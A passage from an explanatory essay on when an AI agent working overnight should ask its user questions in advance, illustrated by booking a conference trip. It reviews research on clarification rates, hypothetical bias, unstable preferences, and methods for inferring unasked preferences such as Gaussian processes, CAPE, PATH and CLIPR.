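But the agent doesn't always have to keep asking at the same rate. Plaut and colleagues also prove that both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks can approach zero. For this, the agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's. The set must also be simple enough to learn from examples, which means it has finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations arise with enough randomness. Their algorithm asks occasionally at random, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

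The guaranteed decline can be very slow. Leaving aside constants and smaller factors, the bound on the number of questions grows as

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million situations, this gives 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. These are upper limits, and an agent might need far fewer in practice.

Booking one trip is a much easier problem than the one the theorem covers. It takes perhaps a few hundred steps, few of them dangerous, and the agent can usually wait safely until morning, whereas the theorem doesn't assume that a safe action exists. The algorithm still suggests a sensible rule for the night. The agent should stop and ask if it meets something unlike anything the researcher has discussed and a mistake would be permanent.

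### How often agents stop to ask

Gulati's team also gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each through 100 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to use the tool, so these rates partly reflect that instruction. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Although GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions, it completed only 3% successfully, compared with Claude's 11%.

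Deployed agents seem to ask less often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the work that follows it. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

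Anthropic reports the reverse in its own data, where Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Claude Code also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, it asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agents in their own data asked so much less often. Their sample covers open-source developers up to September 2026, while Anthropic's covers users of all kinds up to early 2026, so the two may reflect different work. Neither rate shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

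Users seem to have things to say just before the work begins. In Baumann's data, the tool call that ends planning makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the agent's last call before 14.7% of interruptions. The end of planning is therefore a natural time for hypothetical questions, since the agent knows roughly what it will do and the user is still there.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a related division of labour in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it, and each prompt led to about ten actions. This suggests that people are used to settling the goal and leaving the details to the agent, though it doesn't show whether that works best.

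### Sorting the circumstances

Anthropic's advice to developers already sorts questions by whether a mistake would be permanent. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. For users who are away, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests that the model continue with reversible steps and finish everything that doesn't depend on the user's answer. It should then state the assumption it made, or end with the question if a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. The same guide warns that instructions like these can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

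Limiting the questions asked before the task to those about irreversible actions rules out most candidates. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, though, and the share of irreversible actions is probably higher in travel booking.

For an agent that can also ask beforehand, likelihood and the user's availability matter as well. It can sort each circumstance as follows:

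1. If it can make a reasonable choice that the user can cheaply reverse, it uses a default and reports what it did. REVOIR, too, asked less when the user could correct its mistakes.
2. If a mistake would be hard to reverse but the user can reply in time, it asks if the circumstance arises.
3. If she can't reply in time, it asks now, provided that P × G exceeds the question cost.
4. Otherwise it uses the most cautious default.

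The table applies this to the conference trip, with invented likelihoods.

| Circumstance | Likelihood | Can she reverse a mistake? | Can she reply in time? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fits within $1,200 | 30% | No, if the ticket is non-refundable | No, the fare may be gone by morning | Asks now |
| Cheap seats with a long layover go on sale at 3 a.m. | 10% | No | No, they sell out in twenty minutes | Asks now, if the saving is large |
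| A hotel site demands her passport number | 2% | No, once the site has it | Yes, if the room is still free in the morning | Asks if it happens, and withholds the number until then |
| Several similar hotels offer free cancellation | 90% | Yes | Yes | Books one and lists the others |
| An aisle seat is available for $35 | 95% | Usually, by changing seats later | Yes | Takes the free seat and mentions the other |

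As with the layover, a question can be worth asking in the evening even if it concerns a fairly unlikely circumstance. If knowing her answer would improve the result by 8, asking now has a net value of 0.1 × 8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Asking at three in the morning is worth nothing, because she won't see the message in time. If the saving were smaller and her answer improved the result by only 4, the net value of asking now would be −0.1, so the agent should skip the question and ignore those seats.

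The agent can sometimes move a circumstance from one group to another. If it learns in the evening that the airline will hold a fare until noon, the researcher can look at the actual flight over breakfast and decide about the $1,290 total then. The agent doesn't need to ask about the budget before she goes to bed, but it does need a simple standing rule to hold the fare and wait for her reply.

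## Whether answers about imagined situations hold in real ones

The researcher says in the evening that the agent may go over $1,200, and the agent acts on this at three in the morning. Even if the agent understood her perfectly, she might have answered differently if she had seen the real fare. She may never have been in such a situation, or may have answered generously because she wasn't paying yet. She may have had no preference until the agent asked, or may have had one and changed it.

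How much such errors matter depends on the question. In the earlier example, there is a 30% chance that nothing fits the budget, and booking is worth 10 if she accepts the higher total (60% likely) and −20 if she doesn't. If a share e of answers are wrong, the question has a net value of

0.3 × (0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20) − 0.5 = 1.3 − 4.2e

It is therefore worth asking unless more than about 31% of answers are wrong, whereas the passport question becomes useless above about 2%. An agent can work with fairly unreliable answers when the stakes are moderate, but it needs near certainty before relying on an answer that could permit something disastrous.

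### Situations the user has never experienced

People visit ten homes on average when looking for one, and 80% know whether a home is right for them as soon as they step inside. Perrault and Boutilier cite these figures to show how much easier it is to judge something in person than from a description. The researcher may have the same difficulty judging a seven-hour layover from a description if she has never sat through one.

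Their response is a model called experiential elicitation. The agent controls something over a long period, such as the heating in a house, and can ask questions at any point. The accuracy of an answer and the burden of giving it both depend on what the user is experiencing now or has experienced recently. Each question asks how much better one state is than another, for example how much money she would have to save before she would accept a house one degree warmer for an hour. Her reply is the true difference plus a random error, whose typical size is

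σ = a + b × [d(x, y) + min over i of (1 + δ)^(t − i) × (d(x, sᵢ) + d(y, sᵢ))]

Here x and y are the two states she compares, sᵢ is the state she was in at time i, and t is the present. The distance d adds up the differences in temperature, time of day and so on. The constant a is the error that remains even for familiar states, and b sets how quickly errors grow with distance. Because of δ, older experiences help less. At the experiment's rate of 1% an hour, δ roughly doubles the distance to a state she was in three days ago.

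The burden on the user follows the same pattern, but it also rises when the two states are hard for her to tell apart. It is never zero, because any question interrupts her.

Perrault and Boutilier tested the model on simulated homes, using real weather and electricity prices from Austin, Texas. Each simulated user had a favourite indoor temperature between 18 and 22°C, which shifted somewhat with the weather. Every hour, the agent considered asking one question, which compared the likely results of its best and second-best actions. The table gives the average reward in dollars over 1,000 hours, after subtracting question costs.

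| How the agent asked | Questions | Total reward | Reward with later hours discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, and left heating and cooling off | 0 | 514 | 57.3 |
| Every hour | 1,000 | 664 | 48.0 |
| Every hour until it had asked 200 | 200 | 861 | 55.0 |
| Only when a question was worth more than its cost | 180 | 892 | 64.6 |
| Never, because it knew the user's preferences | 0 | 1,248 | 124.6 |

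The agent that asked 200 questions and then stopped comes closest to asking in advance. Its total was almost as high as the selective agent's. With discounting, it did slightly worse than leaving the heating and cooling off, because most of its question costs came at the start. But the discount rate was 1% an hour, so a benefit a week away counted for less than a fifth of an immediate one, and few people would discount the benefits of heating that steeply. The 200-question agent also asked without checking whether each question was worthwhile, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

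A second experiment covered 500 hours of winter, 500 of summer, and then the same winter hours again. When summer arrived, the quality of the agents' plans fell by about 17%, because they had learned little about what users wanted in hot weather. Agents that had already used up their questions did badly in the summer. The selective agent asked more questions when summer began, but not when winter returned, because it still had good information from the first winter.

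The formula used in these experiments made answers about distant situations less accurate. The results therefore show how an agent should behave if people have this weakness, but they don't measure the weakness. Research with people has had mixed results. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) combined earlier survey studies and found that familiarity with the task helped explain how far stated values differed from real ones. In a later review of consumer products, however, people who could test a product beforehand were no better at stating what they would pay for it.

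Medical studies are also hard to interpret on this point. According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation in their present health. Fewer would accept them when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. Patients may underestimate how well they would cope, or they may want less treatment in those conditions. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same patients again after their health had declined.

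If the model is roughly right, the agent should ask about an experience soon after the user has had it. When the researcher comes home from a trip with a long layover, the agent could ask how much she would have paid to avoid it, and use the answer for the next trip. For tonight's trip, it could compare the new layover with one she remembers, because "seven hours in Frankfurt, about twice as long as your stop in Chicago last month" is easier to judge than the number of hours alone.

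### Answers with nothing at stake

The errors in Perrault and Boutilier's model are random, so they cancel out over many questions. But economists have found that some errors mostly go in one direction. People tend to overstate what they would pay for something when they don't actually have to pay. This is the best-known form of hypothetical bias. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues define the bias more broadly as any deviation that arises because people choose in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one.

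In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real prices for the same products. To measure real prices, researchers have to make people pay. In one procedure, a person names the most she would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she has to buy the product at the drawn price. She gains nothing by exaggerating, because she might end up paying more than the product is worth to her.

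People overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, though they understated it in 16 of the 115 comparisons. The gap varied with the product, the participants and the method, as these predictions from Schmidt and Bijmolt's statistical model show.

| Products and participants | People state a price | People choose among products at various prices |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods, general participants | 9% | 19% |
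| Specialty goods, general participants | 28% | 40% |
| Everyday goods, students only | −2% | 7% |

The difference between the two methods surprised many marketing researchers, who had assumed that choosing among products would give more accurate results because it resembles shopping. To learn a spending limit, the agent may do better to ask the researcher for a figure than to infer one from her choices among imaginary trips.

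The studies measured what people would pay for whole products, so they don't show how an agent should apply the 21% correction to an overrun. If she says that $100 over her $1,200 budget is fine, dividing the $100 by 1.21 gives an overrun of about $83. Dividing the $1,300 total by 1.21 gives about $1,074, which is less than her budget.

People's hypothetical answers can also understate what they would pay. Haghani and colleagues cite travel research finding that people value saving time substantially less in hypothetical choices than in real ones. If this applies to the researcher, she may agree in the evening to a long layover that saves $60, but once at the airport be willing to pay more than $60 to avoid it. An agent that assumed all her answers overstated what she would pay would make this mistake worse.

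The budget question can be worth asking even if answers are consistently biased towards yes. Suppose that everyone who would accept the higher total says yes, and so does a share f of those who would object. The net value of asking is then 1.3 − 2.4f, which is positive as long as f is below about 0.54.

An agent's question is also less hypothetical than a survey's. There is a 30% chance that nothing will fit within $1,200, in which case the agent will spend the researcher's money according to her answer. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe a similar method, in which experimenters pick one of a participant's choices at random and make it binding. Because her answer may take effect, she has a reason to answer carefully. The bias should therefore be smaller than in surveys where answers have no consequences, provided she realises that the agent won't ask again.

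Economists have tested several ways to narrow the gap:

- In "cheap talk", the survey warns people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that such warnings lower stated values by about 20% on average, although individual studies disagree about how well they work.
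- A consequentiality script tells people that their answers will affect what happens.
- A certainty follow-up asks people how sure they are, so that researchers can discount hesitant answers.

In a larger review, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), Penn and Hu found that all three methods reduce the bias. They also found less bias in studies where people chose among options, which seems to conflict with Schmidt and Bijmolt's result. The two reviews cover different goods, since Schmidt and Bijmolt included only consumer products, while much of the wider literature concerns public goods such as a cleaner environment. Haghani and colleagues conclude that the methods work overall and recommend that every study use at least one.

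The tests of realism also have limits. Of the comparisons that Haghani's team reviewed, 39 used a more realistic experiment as the standard, and only seven used choices that people made in everyday life without researchers influencing them. There is even less evidence about delegation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks they might give to an agent. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health matters, and often wanted to keep the final say. But the survey asked about imagined situations and didn't observe what people delegated.

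The closest evidence comes from an experiment on agents' permissions, in which people's later decisions matched their earlier answers about three-quarters of the time. If a quarter of the answers to the budget question were wrong, asking it would still have a net value of 0.25, but at that error rate a question with a little less to gain wouldn't be worth asking.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

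Suppose the agent asks, "May I book the two flights as separate tickets?" The researcher may not know that if the first flight is late, the second airline may refuse to rebook her for free. In that case she has no opinion about separate tickets yet, and if the agent presses her for a yes or no, her answer will mean very little.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that most tests of agents wrongly assume users can answer any question about what they want. Their model, CoPref, sorts a user's preferences about a product's features into three kinds, and the same feature can fall into different kinds for different people. A question is enough only for the first kind, preferences the user can already state, such as a shirt size. The second kind forms only when the user sees examples, and the third requires an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ.

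To check the model, the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small, but it is good evidence that people often can't answer straight away. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the answers, because any written preference counted as a success and nobody checked whether it held when the person bought a sweater.

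Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated people shopping for clothes, films and books. An agent talks to a shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences that have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target item, which the researchers took from a real person's purchases or ratings.

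The best result was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. GPT-4.1-mini did best on films, with 46%, and on books, with 20%. The agents could usually find the right item when they knew all of the shopper's preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had a full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to work them out with the shopper. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when simple questions could reveal every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

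For example, in one run with a longer limit of ten turns, a simulated shopper wanted a simple A-line dress, "nothing too fussy", without a hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 began with eight questions. The shopper could say that the dress was for everyday wear and should be plain black, but had no view on length, sleeves or budget, and asked what the different fabrics were like. After an explanation, the shopper chose cotton.

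GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions before it looked at the catalogue, and the shopper could answer only some of them. Several were about pockets, which the shopper had already ruled out. Another was whether "nothing too fussy" meant no ruffles at all, although the target dress had a frill trim. When GPT-5.2 later showed some dresses and described them in detail, the shopper formed many more preferences, and the agent found the right dress on the last turn.

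In a controlled test, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate also rose from 36% to 46% when Saracay's team replaced the agent's descriptions of examples with complete ones. None of the five models regularly offered explanations unless the shopper asked. Current models are much stronger and may do better. The low scores are also partly due to the simulation's rules, which prevented shoppers from answering certain questions however well the agent phrased them.

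CoShop also assumes that each shopper has a fixed target to discover. Once a preference forms, it matches the target and never changes. A real user might form a different preference if the agent showed her different examples.

Stuart Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) considers brief questions that lead someone to make a judgment she wasn't already making. In his invented example, someone is asked what a small violin is worth. If she could be asked at many different times and in many different words, her answers would vary widely, with an average of about 5.5. Some of this variation would be systematic, depending on whether she was asked in the morning, at midday or in the evening, and on whether the question truthfully described the violin as handmade.

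Averaging the answers is one way to settle on a value, but it requires choosing what to count. The evening answers might deserve extra weight because there are fewer of them. The person might have a lasting preference for handmade things, or the word "handmade" might just give her a brief warm feeling. Armstrong thinks the person's opinions about which of her reactions to trust should help decide.

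An agent can't collect all these answers. Armstrong expects that after one or two questions, the person's attitude to the violin would begin to change, and later answers would be less useful. A reader of the post objected that the later answers might be better, because people's opinions usually become more valid when they think longer. Both could be right in different cases. The researcher's later answer is better informed if she has thought about separate tickets for a minute and realised that she might miss her own talk, but not if she has just given in after the agent asked four times.

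Li and colleagues found no sign that questions pushed people's average judgments in one direction, which is mildly reassuring. Armstrong also suggests that an agent could use a single answer by allowing for what it knows influences the user. After observing someone for a long time, it might know that she values things more highly in the evening or reacts to certain words. With a new user, the agent can at least avoid flattering descriptions, since "a relaxed seven-hour stopover" and "seven hours in an airport" may get different answers about the same flight.

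### Preferences that change

In advance care planning, a long-standing medical practice, patients say which treatments they would want near the end of life, partly so that doctors can follow their wishes if the patients can no longer speak for themselves. Similarly, a user who answers an agent's questions before she leaves can't correct her answers when the agent later acts on them.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Earlier reviews had found these fairly stable, but relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed their goals or preferences was about seven percentage points higher for each additional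 round of questions.

These figures may exaggerate how often people change their minds. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as changing if any answer differed during the study, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Suppose a patient's true preference never changes, but she answers a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in ten. Over two rounds, her answers will differ 18% of the time. Over seven rounds, the largest number in the review, the chance that they are not all the same is

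1 − (0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷) ≈ 52%

Inconsistent answers alone could therefore make half of the patients appear to change. However, some studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which lowers the reported rates of change. Several studies also linked changes to patients' health, mood or understanding of their illness, so careless answers probably do not explain all the instability.

Some preferences are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings to the importance of each of five aims, including being comfortable and staying independent, but only 61% did so for extending life. Most participants agreed on the importance of those five aims but were divided about extending life. An agent mainly needs to ask about matters on which people differ, so the 61% figure may be more relevant.

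In one study of where people wanted to die, patients who had no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change their minds. This fits the idea that some first answers reflect preferences that have barely formed. If the researcher says "I suppose so" when asked about the layover, the agent should expect that answer to be more likely to change than a firm no.

Planning in advance didn't clearly make preferences more stable either. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying mainly on documents. For an agent, the equivalent would be to spend less effort collecting answers and more making sure it can reach the user, which is good advice when she can reply.

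The comparison with patients has clear limits when a job lasts one night, and the medical evidence gives little reason to distrust an answer that is eight hours old. A seriously ill patient may receive bad news, go into hospital or lose hope between conversations, and the decision may concern her life. The researcher's budget, grant and opinion of layovers will probably be much the same the next morning.

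Changes in preferences over time matter more for a profile that an agent keeps for years. The researcher may change jobs, have a child or develop a bad back, and her old answers about night flights may then be wrong. Murali and colleagues found no clear effect of the time between assessments, but their analysis of this included only 15 studies. Since the studies link changes to events in patients' lives, an agent should probably pay more attention to signs that the user's situation has changed than to the age of an answer.

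### Making advance answers more reliable

The agent can build several of the economists' methods into the question itself:

"If nothing fits within $1,200, I may find a non-refundable trip for about $1,290. Should I buy it? If you say yes, I will buy it tonight without asking you again. If you say no, I will wait, and the price may rise. How sure are you of your answer?"

This states what will happen in either case and asks how certain she is. If she says "probably", the agent can treat that as a no because the purchase is permanent. Economists have tested stated consequences and certainty questions with many people, but mostly in surveys about products and public goods. These methods probably help agents too, though it is unknown by how much. The agent should avoid a general warning that people overstate what they would accept, unless it knows that they do so on the question at hand. For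 a layover, the warning might not help.

Experiments with people give some support for asking about concrete cases. In Saracay's sweater study, most participants could state a preference after they had seen examples. But Schmidt and Bijmolt's results suggest that asking people to choose among examples is a poor way to find their price limit. An agent could therefore ask for the spending limit as a number and show two real itineraries to find out how the researcher feels about layovers and early departures, though this combination is untested.

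If the agent reads a user's answers back to her, for example "You'd accept up to $1,300 in total, but only if nothing cheaper fits", she can correct a misunderstanding. This won't help if she understands the question but misjudges what she will want. It can also waste her time. About 20% of GPT-5.2's questions in CoShop asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly, which didn't help them form new preferences. One short summary at the end would be better than a series of confirmations. If the user rejects it, the agent should ask what is wrong, because people in Tang's experiment often rejected a plan without giving the fact that would have fixed it. None of these results measure how many mistakes a summary would catch.

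The agent could also confirm an answer the first time it becomes relevant. The researcher would then see the actual fare and could decide whether her earlier answer still applies. After that, the agent would follow the answer without asking. Perrault and Boutilier's simulations support the general idea, but they were designed so that questions about present circumstances were easier and got more accurate answers, and they didn't test this procedure with people. Confirming an answer also requires the user to be available. If the situation first arises while she is asleep and the decision can't wait, the agent can act on her earlier answer and ask about the result at breakfast. Her reaction would come too late for this trip, but the agent could use it to improve the next one.

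Asking again after a set time is the least tested of these remedies. The budget example gives a rough idea of when it would be worthwhile. Suppose the researcher once said yes to going over budget, and there is now a probability p that this is still true. If the agent relies on the old answer, booking has an expected utility of 10p − 20(1 − p). With a new and accurate answer, it would book only if she still accepts, for an expected utility of 10p. The new answer therefore improves the result by 20(1 − p) if the situation arises, and asking again before a trip is worthwhile when

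0.3 × 20 × (1 − p) > 0.5

The agent should therefore ask again once the chance that she has changed her mind exceeds about 8%. If that chance grows by one percentage point a month, the agent should ask after eight or nine months. A new job or a different grant could push the chance above 8% in a day, and the agent should then ask before her next trip, even if she answered recently.

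## Inferring preferences for situations nobody asked about

At two in the morning, the agent has to choose between a $1,180 trip with a non-refundable ticket and a $1,290 trip with a refundable one. The researcher has said it may spend up to $1,300 if nothing cheaper fits. The $1,180 trip fits, but the agent never asked how much more she would pay to be able to cancel.

To apply her other answers to the new situation, the agent needs an assumption that connects the two. It might assume that she treats similar situations alike, or that she resembles other people who gave the same answers. It might also use the fact that some permissions depend on others, or have a language model infer the reasons for her answers. These assumptions don't all lead to the same ticket.

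### Similar situations

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses known values at a few points to estimate the values at others. Here the points are situations, and the values are how much the researcher favours booking. The model assumes that the more alike two situations are, the more closely her preferences in them are correlated. For each situation, it gives an estimate and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

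Suppose a value of 1 means that she clearly favours booking, −1 that she clearly opposes it, and 0 that she doesn't mind. Before she answers anything, the estimate is 0 everywhere and the variance is 1. The correlation between two situations at distance d is

k(d) = exp(−d²/2)

which is 1 at distance 0, about 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3. Her answers also contain some random error, with a variance of 0.1. If she gives a single answer of 1, the predictions at distance d from the situation in the question are

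estimate = k(d) / 1.1

variance = 1 − k(d)² / 1.1

where 1.1 is the prior variance plus the variance of the error.

| Distance from the question | Estimate | Variance | Chance that she favours booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 50% |

Suppose the agent asked the user about going $90 over budget, and each further $50 counts as one unit of distance. If booking is worth 10 when she accepts the total and −20 when she doesn't, the agent should book whenever the chance that she accepts is above two-thirds. It would therefore book at $140 over budget but not at $190. At $240 over, the estimate is almost exactly what it was before she answered. The model is most useful for showing where her answers stop being informative.

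The weak point is how distance is measured. If one unit were $150 instead of $50, a total $240 over budget would be at distance 1, and the agent would book. Data on many choices could reveal the right scale, but three answers from one person are unlikely to. The two tickets show a worse problem. The researcher agreed to pay $1,290 to get to the conference at all. A model that measures distance only in dollars treats the refundable ticket at $1,290 as the same situation and predicts with near certainty that she wants it. A developer could add the purpose of the spending as a second dimension, but would then have to decide how many dollars a difference in purpose is worth.

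The model also assumes that preferences change smoothly. If the researcher's grant pays nothing on a claim above $1,300, her preference drops sharply past that figure, but the model's estimate declines only gradually. The model also assigns the same uncertainty to $40 over budget as to $140, although anyone who accepts $90 would surely accept $40.

With a fixed formula for correlation, the variance of an estimate depends on which questions the agent asked, not on how the user answered them. If she says yes to $90 over and yes to $190 over, the estimate halfway between them is 0.98, with a variance of 0.40. If she says yes to the first and no to the second, the estimate is 0, but the variance is still 0.40. A user whose answers conflict therefore looks no harder to predict than one whose answers agree.

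### Similar people

An agent can also use other people's preferences to predict a user's preferences on matters it hasn't asked about. Suppose half of all travellers are thrifty and half are cautious. Among the thrifty, 90% accept a long layover and 80% accept separate tickets. Among the cautious, the figures are 20% and 10%. Before the agent asks anything, the chance that a traveller accepts separate tickets is 45%. If the researcher accepts a long layover, the chance that she is thrifty rises to 82%, and the chance that she accepts separate tickets rises to 67%. If she refuses the layover, the chance that she accepts separate tickets falls to 18%.

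Bose and colleagues built a system called CAPE on this principle. From the complete preference profiles of many users, CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together. It then summarises a new user's answers as a list of numbers, z, and predicts her preference on each criterion c as

v(c) = β(c) · z + error

where the weights β(c) come from the earlier profiles. CAPE uses the same model to choose its next question, and at the end it fills in the whole profile, including criteria it never asked about.

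In the test, an assistant had to explain the answers to problems in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning in the style each simulated user wanted. Each problem had 15 criteria, and a user typically cared about two to four of them. One user strongly rejected a conversational tone. CAPE inferred that this user might like formality, asked about formal definitions next, and found all three of the user's preferences in five questions. A rival system, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward at the end of each conversation, asked this user the same questions as everyone else and found none of the preferences.

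CAPE averaged 80.8% across the four subjects, against 68.5% for reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0% is a response written without any knowledge of the user and 100% is one written from the full profile. CAPE used about 12,000 parameters, while the reinforcement learning system had 8 billion.

CAPE has a smaller advantage over a simpler baseline than over reinforcement learning. A system that asked nothing and gave everyone the average user's style reached about 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions and its model of how preferences correlate added about five points. Most of that gain came from the correlations. Without them, results stayed close to the average user's level however many questions the system asked. Choosing the questions carefully instead of at random saved only about one question.

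Predictions based on correlations between people fail when someone gives a common answer for an uncommon reason. The researcher may accept a long layover because her brother lives in Frankfurt, which is no indication of whether she would accept separate tickets. The method also needs complete profiles from many people on the matters the agent will face, and a developer would have to collect these for travel bookings. A wrong guess about travel preferences can leave the user with a nonrefundable ticket, which is much worse than the dull explanation that results from a wrong guess about style.

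### Permissions that depend on one another

An agent can infer some preferences without statistics. It can't buy a ticket without using a payment card, so if the researcher forbids it to use her card, she has also forbidden it to buy the ticket. If she allows the purchase, she has also allowed the agent to use her card for it.

Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, build this logic into a neural network called PATH. A developer first draws up a hierarchy in which each permission has "parents", the permissions it requires. For each permission j, the network predicts q(j), the probability that the user grants it given that she has granted everything above it. The final probability is

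p(j) = q(j) × the product of p(k) over all parents k of j

If there is an 80% chance that the researcher lets the agent use her card, a 90% chance that she lets it enter her personal details, and a 75% chance that she lets it buy a ticket if she allows both, the chance that it may buy the ticket is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 54%. Since q(j) can't exceed 1, no permission can be more likely than one it depends on, so the agent will never conclude that it may buy the ticket but may not use the card.

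Multiplying the parents' probabilities assumes that the parents are independent, which they often aren't. If everyone who allows the card also allows the personal details, the chance that a user allows both is 80%, not 72%, and the true figure for the purchase is 60%. Training can partly correct for this by raising q(j), but q(j) can't exceed 1.

Cui and colleagues first tested PATH on simulated users with 171 permissions, hiding about 65% of their decisions. They measured AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen granted permission above a randomly chosen refused one, where guessing scores 0.5. PATH scored 0.90 and the best other method 0.89, but PATH had an advantage because the simulated decisions followed the same parent-and-child rule it uses. In a second test, on profiles and answers that ChatGPT wrote for 500 imaginary people, PATH scored 0.77 and the best other method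 0.75. A method that predicted every permission separately contradicted the hierarchy in 6% of its predictions in the first test and 12% in the second.

PATH also bases its predictions on a user's background, such as her age and trust in AI, and does not use her earlier answers. An agent that asks questions in advance would have to add those answers to the inputs.

Permissions can also differ in how much they give away. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who let a bank have her full social security number to open an account. If the bank later asks for only part of the number for the same purpose, her earlier permission covers it. The paper's system, ARIEL, looks for earlier requests that differ from the new one in a single respect, such as the type of data or who receives it. A language model ranks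 the two differing values, for example by how sensitive the data is. The system then allows the request if the user allowed something at least as sensitive, and refuses it if she refused something no more sensitive. If her earlier answers conflict, it follows the majority, and if there is no majority, it asks her.

ARIEL uses the same ranking of sensitivity whether the recipient is a parent or a friend, and that ranking can be wrong for a particular user. Flemings and colleagues note that someone might guard her income more closely than her social security number with a parent, and do the reverse with a friend.

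By this reasoning, the researcher's permission doesn't extend to the refundable ticket, because she allowed the agent to go over $1,200 only if nothing cheaper fitted. But the reasoning only covers what the agent may do, and she could still wake up and wish it had bought the refundable ticket.

### The reason behind an answer

The researcher may have agreed to spend $1,290 because she can't miss this conference, or because $90 doesn't matter much to her. Only the second reason suggests that she might also pay for the right to cancel. A language model can use clues in what she wrote to judge which reason is more likely. For example, "I'm giving the opening talk" would favor the first.

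In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) present CLIPR, a system that starts with sample tasks in which several actions would be acceptable and asks the user about the preferences that would decide between them. A language model then turns the conversation into a short list of written rules, which CLIPR applies to new tasks.

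In a study with 30 people, CLIPR asked up to five open questions about food and drink, then chose what to serve or do in 55 kitchen scenarios. It picked the action the participant preferred in 84.0% of familiar scenarios, compared with 69.5% for GATE, which works from the raw conversation. In unfamiliar scenarios, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, a difference not reported as significant.

Written rules may explain only part of CLIPR's lead over GATE in familiar scenarios. CLIPR assumes that the user accepts or corrects each decision, and when its accuracy drops unexpectedly, it asks her another question and revises the rules. GATE had no chance to do this, and neither would an agent working overnight.

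The rules can also differ from what the person said. When asked about drinks with a meal, one participant answered "Cold, always", and wanted no caffeine after 2 p.m. CLIPR's rules were to serve all drinks cold and to avoid caffeine after lunch. Nearly all participants agreed that the rules represented them accurately, so such differences may be minor or easy to overlook.

One safeguard is to check a supposed reason against the user's other answers. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) splits each inferred preference into parts, because only some of them may be right. A language model then rates how well each part fits several examples of the user's behaviour, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). The system drops any part that averages below 0.25 over at least two examples. On writing tasks with simulated users, it outperformed CIPHER, an earlier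 method that infers preferences from users' corrections, by 41%. For the conference trip, the researcher's refusal to pay $35 for an aisle seat would count against a rule such as "she is relaxed about money".

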